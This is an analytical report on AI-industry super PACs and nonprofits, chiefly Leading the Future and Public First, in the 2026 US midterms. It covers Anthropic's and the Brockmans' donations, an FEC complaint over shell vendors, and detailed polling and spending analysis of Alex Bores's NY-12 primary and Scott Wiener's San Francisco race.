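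Axios pointed out that a technology company might concentrate on the states because their legislatures pass bills much more easily than Congress does. Congress rarely passes bills of any kind, which helps lobbyists who want to stop regulation. Meta funded these committees itself, whereas with OpenAI there is a question about whether a donor acted for the company.

### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

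Former members of Congress Brad Carson (an Oklahoma Democrat) and Chris Stewart (a Utah Republican) founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Its central organisation, the political nonprofit Public First Action, works with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC can support either.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the nonprofit would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. The announcement did not mention a ban on using the money in elections. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, presented the gift as support for a group backing congressional candidates.

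Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. This time it said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at the federal, state or local level. Under those terms, none of the $40 million could pay for ads urging people to vote for Alex Bores or anyone else.

Public First could have met this condition and still paid for nearly all of its campaigns with other donors' money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's total at the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, so about $60 million had come from other donors. The group says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. The condition has limited practical effect because using Anthropic's money for educational work leaves the nonprofit more of its other donations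 to spend on elections.

The public does not know who gave most of that $60 million. In April, Axios described Anthropic as the only donor that Public First Action had disclosed. In the second quarter, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent heavily to support Bores. Public First is less transparent about its donors than the main Leading the Future super PAC, whose largest donors appear in its filings.

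Anthropic's employees and executives have also given as individuals, and the company's condition does not apply to their money. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First PAC. That committee raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave Public First PAC more than $2 million.

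In April 2026 Anthropic also formed AnthroPAC, an ordinary PAC that gives directly to candidates of both parties. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), it is funded by employees, who can each voluntarily contribute up to $5,000 a year. It cannot raise as much as the super PACs, but the company can use it to support sitting members of Congress.

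### Guardrails Alliance

A much smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June 2026, the week before the New York primary. Its money came from technology workers, labour unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026). The founders, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, are progressive organisers whose case is more partisan than Public First's. Blavity quotes Thomas as saying that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector.

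Seven OpenAI employees gave the group more than $215,000, Fearn reported. That is under one per cent of what the Brockmans gave to the other side, but the donations showed that some OpenAI staff opposed the company president's political spending. Guardrails Alliance reported nearly $400,000 in cash at the end of June, far below the $5 million in the headline. It may have spent the rest on the primary, or the $5 million may have included money that donors had only promised.

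### What each side wants

Leading the Future and Meta argue that different rules in each state will slow American companies and help China overtake them. A developer usually offers the same model throughout the country, so it would have to comply with every state's rules or build different versions. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president for public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". Leading the Future wants a single national framework instead, and Moffatt and Vlasto say that framework should create jobs and protect users, families and communities.

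The patchwork argument applies better to the hundreds of state bills on all aspects of AI than to the frontier laws in California and New York. Those two laws are so similar that, for now, a company that complies with one has done most of the work needed to comply with the other. Leading the Future has itself endorsed the final RAISE Act, according to Transformer.

Public First argues that the industry has too much influence over the rules that govern it, and that legislators who propose safeguards need protection. In June 2026 Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

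Anthropic's February announcement listed the priorities it shared with the group: transparency from developers of powerful models, controls on exports of AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. By July the company was arguing that transparency was no longer enough. It wanted independent evaluation of dangerous models, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Together, these measures would go further than either the California or the New York law.

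Both networks say they want Congress to act, but they disagree about what should then happen to state laws. Leading the Future's campaign called for a national policy that overrides them. Public First Action opposes federal preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. A weak federal law that cancelled the RAISE Act could therefore satisfy Leading the Future's demand for uniformity, but Public First Action would consider it a defeat.

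### The objection that both sides are AI money

Campaign finance reformers object to both networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that a few AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. It groups Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. It argues that a very small number of rich donors influence which candidates can compete and which policies they discuss, while other people affected by AI have no comparable way to be heard.

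Anthropic answers that its favoured policies would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denies trying to hold back smaller competitors, saying it wants transparency rules to apply only to companies that develop the most powerful models. This is a fair reply to the charge that it is buying lighter regulation, but a weaker one to the suspicion that it gains from rules it can follow more easily than its rivals can, since the major developers had already published safety frameworks before state laws required them.

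Leading the Future described itself at its launch as the AI industry's "political and policy center of gravity", and argues that what helps AI companies will also bring the country jobs, growth and security. Brockman gave a similar reason for his donations, writing in a post quoted by Business Insider (2026) that the United States "must work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" to develop AI responsibly and remain competitive.

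Neither reply answers the Campaign Legal Center's main objection, which is to the concentration of money and would hold even if one side's policies were entirely right. Guardrails Alliance can answer it better, because its donors include unions and parents, but it has had little money to spend. A state legislator who accepts Public First's help against an industry attack lets the opponent say that an AI company is paying for both campaigns.

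### OpenAI and its president

Leading the Future's filings list Greg and Anna Brockman as the donors, although journalists often call it an OpenAI super PAC. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), OpenAI said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded PAC. It described the Brockmans' involvement with Leading the Future as personal and said it did not direct the group's activities and could not see its operations.

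Others dispute how complete that separation was. Transformer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up the network. OpenAI acknowledges that he did so in 2025 but says he has no current role. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto rather than with him.

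Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. The public cannot check either claim, because the nonprofit does not have to publish its donors. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he wrote OpenAI. His messages are good evidence that someone inside the network saw the company as a backer, but weaker evidence that the company gave money.

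In the weeks around the June statement, the network's positions moved closer to OpenAI's. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois frontier AI bill, and Build American AI endorsed it soon afterwards, once the legislature had passed it. The American Innovators Network, another group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, had opposed both that bill and the RAISE Act. Either OpenAI's influence or a decision to stop fighting measures that had already passed could explain the change.

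In its statement, OpenAI also criticised groups that use "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as the work of ordinary citizens. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on the social network X.

### The complaint about hidden payments

On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) against two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. The complaint is about the companies the super PACs paid and does not accuse either super PAC of hiding donors. Federal law requires a committee to disclose who receives its money. A committee may not evade that rule by paying its suppliers through a shell company, which has little or no business of its own.

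According to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big made 96.8 per cent of its payments, more than $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission made 94.4 per cent of its payments, more than $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on ads. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that both companies gave mail centres as their official locations.

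The Campaign Legal Center argues in its complaint that such new companies could not have supplied the wide range of services the super PACs reported buying. It suggests that established vendors may have wanted to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation, or for working with a network that supports both parties. This explanation would fit the evidence, but it is a guess.

The practice apparently continued on a larger scale. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations by late October. That is about three times the amount in the May complaint. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

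A quick ruling was unlikely. In September, Hindustan Times' *Why Trump's remarks on MAGA Inc super PAC led to FEC complaint* reported that the FEC did not have enough members to meet. The allegation therefore remained untested through the election, and voters could see how much the super PACs had spent but not who had made and placed most of the ads.

### The donors who stopped giving

Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026. It told The New York Times in February that the second payment would come in the first quarter. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, it had not come by the end of the second quarter. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about the distraction the group had caused. The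 Times first reported the message on 30 September.

The dates suggest that the withdrawal came before Bores's defeat, although NDTV Profit places it afterwards. Brockman wrote ten days after OpenAI's statement of 1 June, and New York voted later that month. The backlash over the campaign against Bores may well have influenced him. OpenAI employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and Brockman had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Guardrails Alliance credited the withdrawal to pressure from inside and outside the company.

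Ties to the network were also becoming awkward for Democrats. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that about 100 Democratic campaign staff members urged party leaders in September to reject its money. Conway, whom NDTV Profit describes as the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself in mid-October. His spokesperson said he would not give again, and he started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. He had similarly broken with Fairshake in 2024, when it backed a Republican Senate candidate in Ohio.

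The network still had ample money after the two departures. It reported $34 million on hand in October and had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by October 26. But the departures made it more dependent on Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, who had supplied about two-thirds of the main super PAC's receipts up to June. Conway's exit also weakened the network's claim to speak for donors of both parties, which matters most in states like New York and California, where Democrats write the AI laws.

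## New York: the campaign against Alex Bores

By June 2026 Alex Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed, and the network had spent more on his primary than on any other race, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Just after the vote, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put the network's total spending for the election cycle at about $24 million. About a third of that, roughly $8 million, was spent attacking Bores, whose main rival had co-sponsored the same AI safety bill.

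### The candidates and the district

Bores has represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the State Assembly since January 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science, used to work at Palantir and was the chief sponsor of the RAISE Act. If elected, he would have been only the second Democrat in Congress with a computer science degree, according to NewsGhana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate*. Bores thought the industry had targeted him partly because his degree meant it could not dismiss him as someone who did not understand the technology.

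Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District in October 2025. The district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per head in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Jerry Nadler, who had been in Congress since 1992, was retiring. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that the area is so Democratic that the primary winner was sure to win in November.

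Micah Lasher, who won, represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly and had worked for Nadler and as policy director to Governor Kathy Hochul. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. Hochul and Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor, also backed him. The other leading candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, and the lawyer George Conway. Bores had the support of Carolyn Maloney, who had represented much of the East Side in Congress for 30 years. Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* described the race as a contest between the East Side and the West Side, a division unrelated to AI.

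Bores's platform went well beyond the RAISE Act. He proposed mandatory reporting and independent safety testing for frontier models, and contingency plans that could include a way to shut AI down in a catastrophe. In April he also proposed taxes on AI use and on equity in frontier AI companies to fund direct payments that would compensate for lost jobs.

### The announcement of November 2025

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025. In a statement carried by Newsio, its leaders, Moffatt and Vlasto, called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. The legislature had passed the bill, but Hochul had not yet signed it, so the industry could still hope to change or stop it. Bores said the network's donors had pledged $10 million to defeat him.

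Bores treated the announcement as a compliment. In a reply quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, he said that if the donors were scared of regulation by people who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves". The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the RAISE Act, called the attack "a badge of honor" the same day.

Bores also used the attack to ask for donations, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*. It is unclear how much that appeal raised. By 3 June 2026 his campaign had raised about $3.7 million, more than Lasher's $2.6 million but less than Schlossberg's $3.9 million or Conway's $6.6 million. Employees of AI companies gave his campaign more than $450,000 directly, Transformer reported. The attack may have helped him raise more than Lasher, but super PACs later spent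 much more than these sums on his behalf.

### From the "patchwork" to Palantir

Before the ads appeared, Bores expected the network's campaign against him to have little to do with AI policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). But in its first ad, released in late 2025, the network criticized his support for regulation and argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

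The later ads were closer to what Bores had expected. They accused him of building and selling the technology that made deportations possible, and criticized him for taking donations from Palantir employees. Bores said he had quit Palantir in 2019 because of its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. His campaign sent one of Leading the Future's affiliates a cease-and-desist letter alleging that the ads were false and defamatory. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir.

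The change of subject made sense in this district. Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026) found that 89 per cent of the 608 likely Democratic primary voters surveyed in late February disapproved of President Trump. An ad that tied Bores to Trump's deportations gave those voters a reason to vote against him, while a warning about inconsistent state rules probably meant little to most of them.

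The survey also suggests that the negative messages were reaching voters. About 80 per cent of respondents had seen, heard or read at least a little about Bores lately. Asked about its tone, 56 per cent said it was mostly negative and 9 per cent said it was mostly positive. Bores and Lasher had the same favourable rating, 25 per cent, but Bores's unfavourable rating was 19 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for Lasher.

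DREAM NYC, a group that supported Bores, commissioned the poll, according to Briefly. The poll did not ask where people had heard the criticism, so some of it may have come from news coverage. Paid ads are still the most likely reason that most of what voters had heard about a little-known Assembly member was negative.

### The groups that came to his defence

Brad Carson of Public First said in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that candidates should not have to fear "the Death Star" coming to destroy them for raising the issue. The group's first reported effort for Bores was a modest $450,000, according to NewsGhana, and the Palantir ads were already running by then.

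Shortly before the vote, Newsday reported that Public First had spent more than $6 million supporting Bores through one of its super PACs, Jobs and Democracy PAC. By the end of the race, that PAC had spent more than $13 million, so over half of its support seems to have come near the end of the campaign.

Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and an investor in Anthropic, funded another super PAC, You Can Push Back. He told Newsday that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. OpenAI denies directing Leading the Future. Larsen's statement is the clearest evidence that the attack brought Bores money he would not otherwise have received. DREAM NYC drew its money from AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

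Bores's opponents used this help against him. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Congress, just as Leading the Future had predicted. Schlossberg told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" and that the fight had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors. Carson replied that his organisation had raised $30 million before Anthropic gave it anything, and described the dispute as one between two philosophical movements, each with wealthy supporters. Anthropic said only after the primary that its gifts to Public First could not be used for election work.

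### How the spending totals fit together

Transformer gives the most detailed breakdown of spending by AI groups, and NOTUS adds the committee that supported Lasher.

| Group | Main source of money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | The Public First network | For Bores | Over $13 million |
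| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people with links to AI safety and effective altruism | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| A Bloomberg-backed super PAC | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | About $10 million |

The largest total for AI money, over $27 million, includes the first four groups, with about $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. A smaller total, about $21 million, includes only the two main networks, Public First and Leading the Future, and leaves out Larsen's committee and DREAM NYC.

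Michigan Public's total of more than $15 million also combines spending for and against Bores by groups linked to Anthropic and to OpenAI's investors. It is lower because it dates from before the primary, when much of the late spending had not yet appeared in federal filings. It is a different figure from Public First's spending on Bores, which was about $13 million.

These totals exclude Bloomberg's $10 million, which had nothing to do with AI. With it, the sum is about $37 million, most of the $40 million that all outside groups spent in the district. The super PACs that supported Bores spent about five times what his own campaign had raised by early June.

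### The primary of 23 June

Lasher won the certified count with 41,940 votes (38.9 per cent) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9 per cent), a margin of 4,303. Schlossberg came third with 10.9 per cent, followed by Nina Schwalbe with 7.2 and Conway with 6.1. PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported nearly the same shares in the election-night count, with Lasher at 39.04 per cent and Bores at 35.01.

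Lasher easily won the Upper West Side, as expected. He also won many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected to go to Bores, who represents part of that neighbourhood. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay, Hudson Yards and Midtown.

The polls had shown a similar split by age. In the Public Policy Polling survey, 31 per cent of voters aged 45 or under supported Bores, but only 10 per cent of those over 65 did, while Lasher's support was about the same in all age groups. A later Siena poll for AARP, the organisation for older Americans, surveyed voters aged 50 and over and found Lasher ahead by 32 per cent to 21.

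Attack ads may have done more damage among older voters. In February, 26 per cent of voters over 65 had an unfavourable opinion of Bores, compared with 10 per cent of the youngest group. But both groups were about equally likely to describe what they had heard about him as mostly negative. Younger voters may have discounted the ads, or they may have preferred a 35-year-old former programmer regardless of the ads. Without a poll by age from before the ads ran, nobody can tell how much of the gap they caused.

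### Whether the money beat him

Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, who lost by four points. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. Kalla and Broockman's findings make it plausible, though far from certain, that a campaign like this could shift that many votes in a primary.

But the AI groups that supported Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. AI money as a whole would have reduced his vote only if each dollar spent attacking him had about 2.4 times the effect of each dollar spent supporting him. This is possible, since the attacks began months earlier and reached voters who knew little about him. However, the effects of ads fade quickly, which should have favoured the side that spent most of its money late.

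Bloomberg's $10 million and Leading the Future's spending came to about $18 million, close to the $19 million spent for Bores. The former mayor spent at least as much supporting Lasher as Leading the Future spent on its whole attack on Bores. He promoted Lasher directly, while the attack could also have sent voters to Schlossberg or Conway.

The retiring congressman and the governor also backed Lasher. When Leading the Future entered the race in November, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 61 per cent chance of winning and Bores 10 per cent. The day before the election they gave Lasher 68 per cent and Bores 31. Schlossberg, however, led most polls in February and March, and several polls in May put Bores slightly ahead of Lasher. Lasher's early advantage was therefore mostly in endorsements and expectations, but traders already favoured him before the network had bought any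 ads.

The case that Leading the Future beat Bores is weak, and Lasher's backing is enough to explain the result on its own. Leading the Future's spending could have decided such a close race only if most of the $19 million for Bores would have arrived without it. The attack would then have needed to reduce his vote by only about 4,300 to change the result. But Larsen's statement suggests that the attack brought in much of that money. In that case, Bores would have been without most of his outside support if Leading the Future had stayed out of the race, and he might have done worse.

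### Whether the attack raised him

Some of Bores's supporters believe the attack nearly won him the seat. Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supported the RAISE Act. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) made a similar argument the day before the vote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*. Michigan Public also said that the ads, mailers and texts had mainly raised his profile in a crowded field.

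Schoen Cooperman Research, Hart Research, Honan Strategy Group, Tavern Research and GQR (*Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary*, 2026) polled the race in 2026 and published their results. Emerson College Polling conducted the last poll of the full electorate in this list. The figures are percentages.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
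| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 | 33 |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| 9–13 March | Hart | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 31 |
| 16–22 April | Honan | 19 | 28 | 20 | 9 | 23 |
| 6–9 May | Hart | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 28 |
| 11–15 May | Tavern | 20 | 16 | 17 | 9 | 28 |
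| 12–14 May | GQR | 26 | 23 | 14 | 17 | – |
| 16–17 May | Emerson | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 32 |
| 23 June | Certified result | 34.9 | 38.9 | 10.9 | 6.1 | – |

None of these polls predates the attack, so they cannot confirm Calvin's starting figure. The only one with Bores in single digits began eleven weeks after Leading the Future named him as a target. His support may well have been lower in November, but being named had not made him a leading candidate by early February.

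The same poll had Lasher at 8 per cent. Between that poll and the final result, Bores gained about 26 points, rising from 9 per cent to 35, and Lasher gained about 31, although no AI group had attacked Lasher or spent heavily to support him. Both men gained as undecided voters made up their minds and as Schlossberg and Conway lost support, so the attack on Bores cannot explain all of his rise.

Comparing polls from different firms is also risky. In overlapping surveys in the last week of February, GQR had Bores at 11 per cent and Public Policy Polling had him at 20. The sponsors' interests may explain part of the difference, since the Public Policy Polling survey came from a group that supported Bores and the GQR memo promoted Conway's chances. Changes within one firm's polls are a better guide, but these also vary between firms. In Hart's polls, Bores gained two points between March and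 May while Lasher gained six. In GQR's polls, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher 12, though both gains look larger because the May poll did not report undecided voters separately.

The timing of the support for Bores makes the backlash argument harder to test. By late February he had been under attack for three months, most of the money for him had yet to arrive, and most voters reported hearing mainly bad things about him. His support in the May polls was still mostly around 20 per cent. He finished with 35 per cent, after Jobs and Democracy PAC appears to have at least doubled its spending in the final period. This pattern fits an indirect backlash, in which the attack angered donors who then paid for ads, better than a direct one, in which voters rallied to him because they disliked Leading the Future. It also fits a simpler explanation, that undecided voters in a crowded primary moved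 to the two strongest candidates.

The attack brought Bores attention and money, and Axios described him as having risen to national prominence as the network's top target. It is unproven whether the attack also won him votes. Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, reported that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt his chances of winning.

Better data might separate the two effects in a different kind of race. Vavreck and Sides compared television markets, but that method cannot work inside the 12th District because all of Manhattan is in one market. Both sides also advertised to the same voters over the same months, and one side was involved largely because of the other.

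Why Bores gained matters to a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill. If voters resented the attack, another target could hope for the same reaction. But if he gained because donors spent $19 million on him, another target can expect the same only if those donors are willing to spend again. They had special reasons to support Bores, who was the first politician to be attacked and whose Manhattan race got national coverage. Few sponsors of state AI bills could count on that much support.

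### Lasher's position on AI

Lasher, who won the seat, also supports AI regulation. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned for a national moratorium on building data centres, limits on government use of AI for mass surveillance, and a national wage insurance programme. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Carson had already told Newsday that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way".

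Some people expected Lasher to be worse for the industry than Bores. According to an article on Encode's website, the AI policy analyst Dean Ball argued this on the grounds that Lasher wanted a moratorium on data centre construction and Bores did not. A moratorium would limit the computing power available to every AI company, which a transparency law does not do.

The two men still differed in their AI priorities. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, but Lasher's published commitments were mostly about data centres, surveillance and jobs. Bores had made catastrophic risk the centre of his campaign and had detailed plans for independent testing of frontier models. The two would probably vote the same way on a frontier AI safety bill that reached the House floor, but Bores was much more likely to write one. Losing him has a real effect, but probably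 a small one in the short term. Molly White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much influence on AI regulation over the next couple of years.

Leading the Future's campaign against Bores makes more sense as a warning to other politicians than as an attempt to change how the district's representative voted. Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told Newsday that such a liberal district was an odd place for groups friendly to Trump to spend money. Bores himself described the campaign as a warning in The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026).

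Both men had put their names to the RAISE Act, but the network attacked only Bores, its chief sponsor. A state legislator could reasonably conclude that leading an AI safety bill is dangerous, but that co-sponsoring and voting for one carries little risk. If many legislators drew that conclusion, few would be willing to lead such bills, even though plenty would vote for them.

### What each side claimed afterwards

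Bores conceded defeat but argued that the attack had failed. "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," he told supporters, according to NOTUS, but he said powerful people had decided to make an example of him. In a statement quoted by Moore, he said the industry's donors had tried to make people afraid and had instead "learned just how ready people are to push back". He put their spending at over $10 million, the amount originally pledged, but counts made after the vote put it at just over $8 million.

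Bores's loss disappointed Public First, which had outspent its opponents. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". It could still tell future candidates that it had kept its promise to defend Bores and that he had come close to winning.

On election night Vlasto issued a general statement for Leading the Future in favour of a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". It did not mention Bores. Calvin, an ally of Bores, took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. There are other possible explanations. The winner had just criticized the network in public, and boasting would have drawn more attention to a campaign that was already unpopular with some OpenAI employees.

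After Katie Porter's defeat in 2024, Fairshake boasted about the end of her career in Congress. White had predicted that whichever AI network won in Manhattan would likewise use the victory to threaten other candidates. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted but did not use it that way. That probably weakened the warning, although state legislators could still see that the chief sponsor of the RAISE Act had faced an $8 million attack and lost.

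Soon after the primary, the network also announced $600,000 for Jay Feely, a Republican running for the House in Arizona, according to the article on Encode's website. This time it was supporting a candidate who agreed with it. Speaking of the Manhattan contest, Kovacevich told Rogelberg that it was "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon".

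## California and Colorado: Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel win seats in Congress

Two other state legislators who wrote AI laws ran for the House of Representatives in 2026, and both won in November. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will take over Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat. Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI law, defeated a Republican congressman in a district north of Denver. Public First supported both candidates. Leading the Future and Meta apparently spent nothing against either, so neither race repeated the Manhattan contest.

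### Wiener's record before the campaign

Wiener looked like a more obvious target than Alex Bores. Fortune (2026) dates AI companies' serious involvement in elections to SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Even Anthropic, which later gave money to Public First, told Wiener in an open letter that it could not support the bill without amendments, according to KQED. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed a month after Leading the Future named California one of its first four states.

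San Francisco voters knew Scott Wiener mostly for work other than AI. They elected him to the city's Board of Supervisors in 2010 and to the state Senate in 2016. He has written more than 100 laws, and the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) discusses his work on housing, transgender rights and drug prices as well as AI. Polls before the primary found that 97 per cent of voters recognised his name, according to Legis1.

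Scott Wiener's campaign advertised his record on AI. Its *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) calls him "the first American legislator to prove he can take on Big Tech". In May, the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026) reported that he had promised to seek national versions of California's AI safety and net neutrality rules.

### Abundant Future and the June primary

California puts candidates from all parties on one primary ballot, and the top two advance to November. In San Francisco, where Pelosi won about 81 per cent of the vote in 2024, the leading candidates were all Democrats. Wiener's main rivals were Connie Chan, a member of the Board of Supervisors, and Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy former software engineer who had been chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

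In the 2 June primary, Wiener won 41 per cent of the vote, Chan 30 and Chakrabarti 18, although Chakrabarti had spent at least $8.8 million. Before the primary, Wiener had raised roughly $4 million and Chan about $457,000, according to Legis1.

A super PAC called Abundant Future also worked for Wiener. Its reported donors included:

- Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, with $500,000
- Smart Justice California Action Fund, with about $250,000
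- Chris Larsen, who also funded a super PAC for Bores, with at least $100,000
- Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, with $25,000.

The Information reported in June that Public First had already given money to support Wiener, but the exact date of the gift is unclear. Legis1 says Abundant Future spent much of its money attacking Chakrabarti. One March mailer imitated a holiday postcard and read "Saikat Chakrabarti sends greetings from Maryland". It referred to a news report that he had once declared a house there as his primary residence. He called the declaration a paperwork mistake.

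The mailers seem to have had some effect. Chakrabarti's canvassers told Mission Local (2026) that voters' questions sounded as if they came straight from the attack mailers. His staff thought Ocasio-Cortez's refusal to endorse him mattered more, and he also lacked support from unions and city politicians. Public First's $500,000 probably helped Wiener a little in a primary he was likely to lead anyway.

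Chakrabarti wanted to turn struggling AI companies into public utilities, according to The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (2026). So Public First helped fund attacks on a candidate who wanted more government control of the industry than Wiener did. That makes sense if the group aimed to reward a legislator who had already passed a safety law, rather than to elect the industry's harshest critic.

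A second super PAC, Families for an Affordable SF, had spent more than $260,000 to support Wiener by the end of March. Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener’s super PAC is a dark-money mess* reported that the PAC openly planned canvassing with his campaign and paid some of the same staff. Super PACs are normally banned from coordinating with campaigns, but in 2024 the FEC began to allow them to work together on canvassing. An industry super PAC could use the same exception to help a candidate.

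### The November contest with Connie Chan

Pelosi endorsed Chan in May, shortly before the primary. By autumn Chan also had the support of Senator Adam Schiff, major labour unions and Chakrabarti, who provided canvassers and cash. Wiener had the endorsement of the state and local Democratic parties and more than half of the city's supervisors.

Both candidates wanted to regulate AI. They disagreed most clearly over a national moratorium on data centres, which Chan supported and Wiener opposed (Mission Local, 2026). Chan also said she was sceptical about AI and would try to limit the jobs lost to it. As in Manhattan, where Micah Lasher supported a data centre moratorium, a rival of the legislator who wrote the safety law proposed the strictest limits on building AI infrastructure.

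Voters began to ask more about AI in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused AI firms of gambling with people's lives. *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) reported that both campaigns' canvassers had to prepare for harder questions. Wiener's record may have helped him in those conversations, but Chan could also promise voters regulation.

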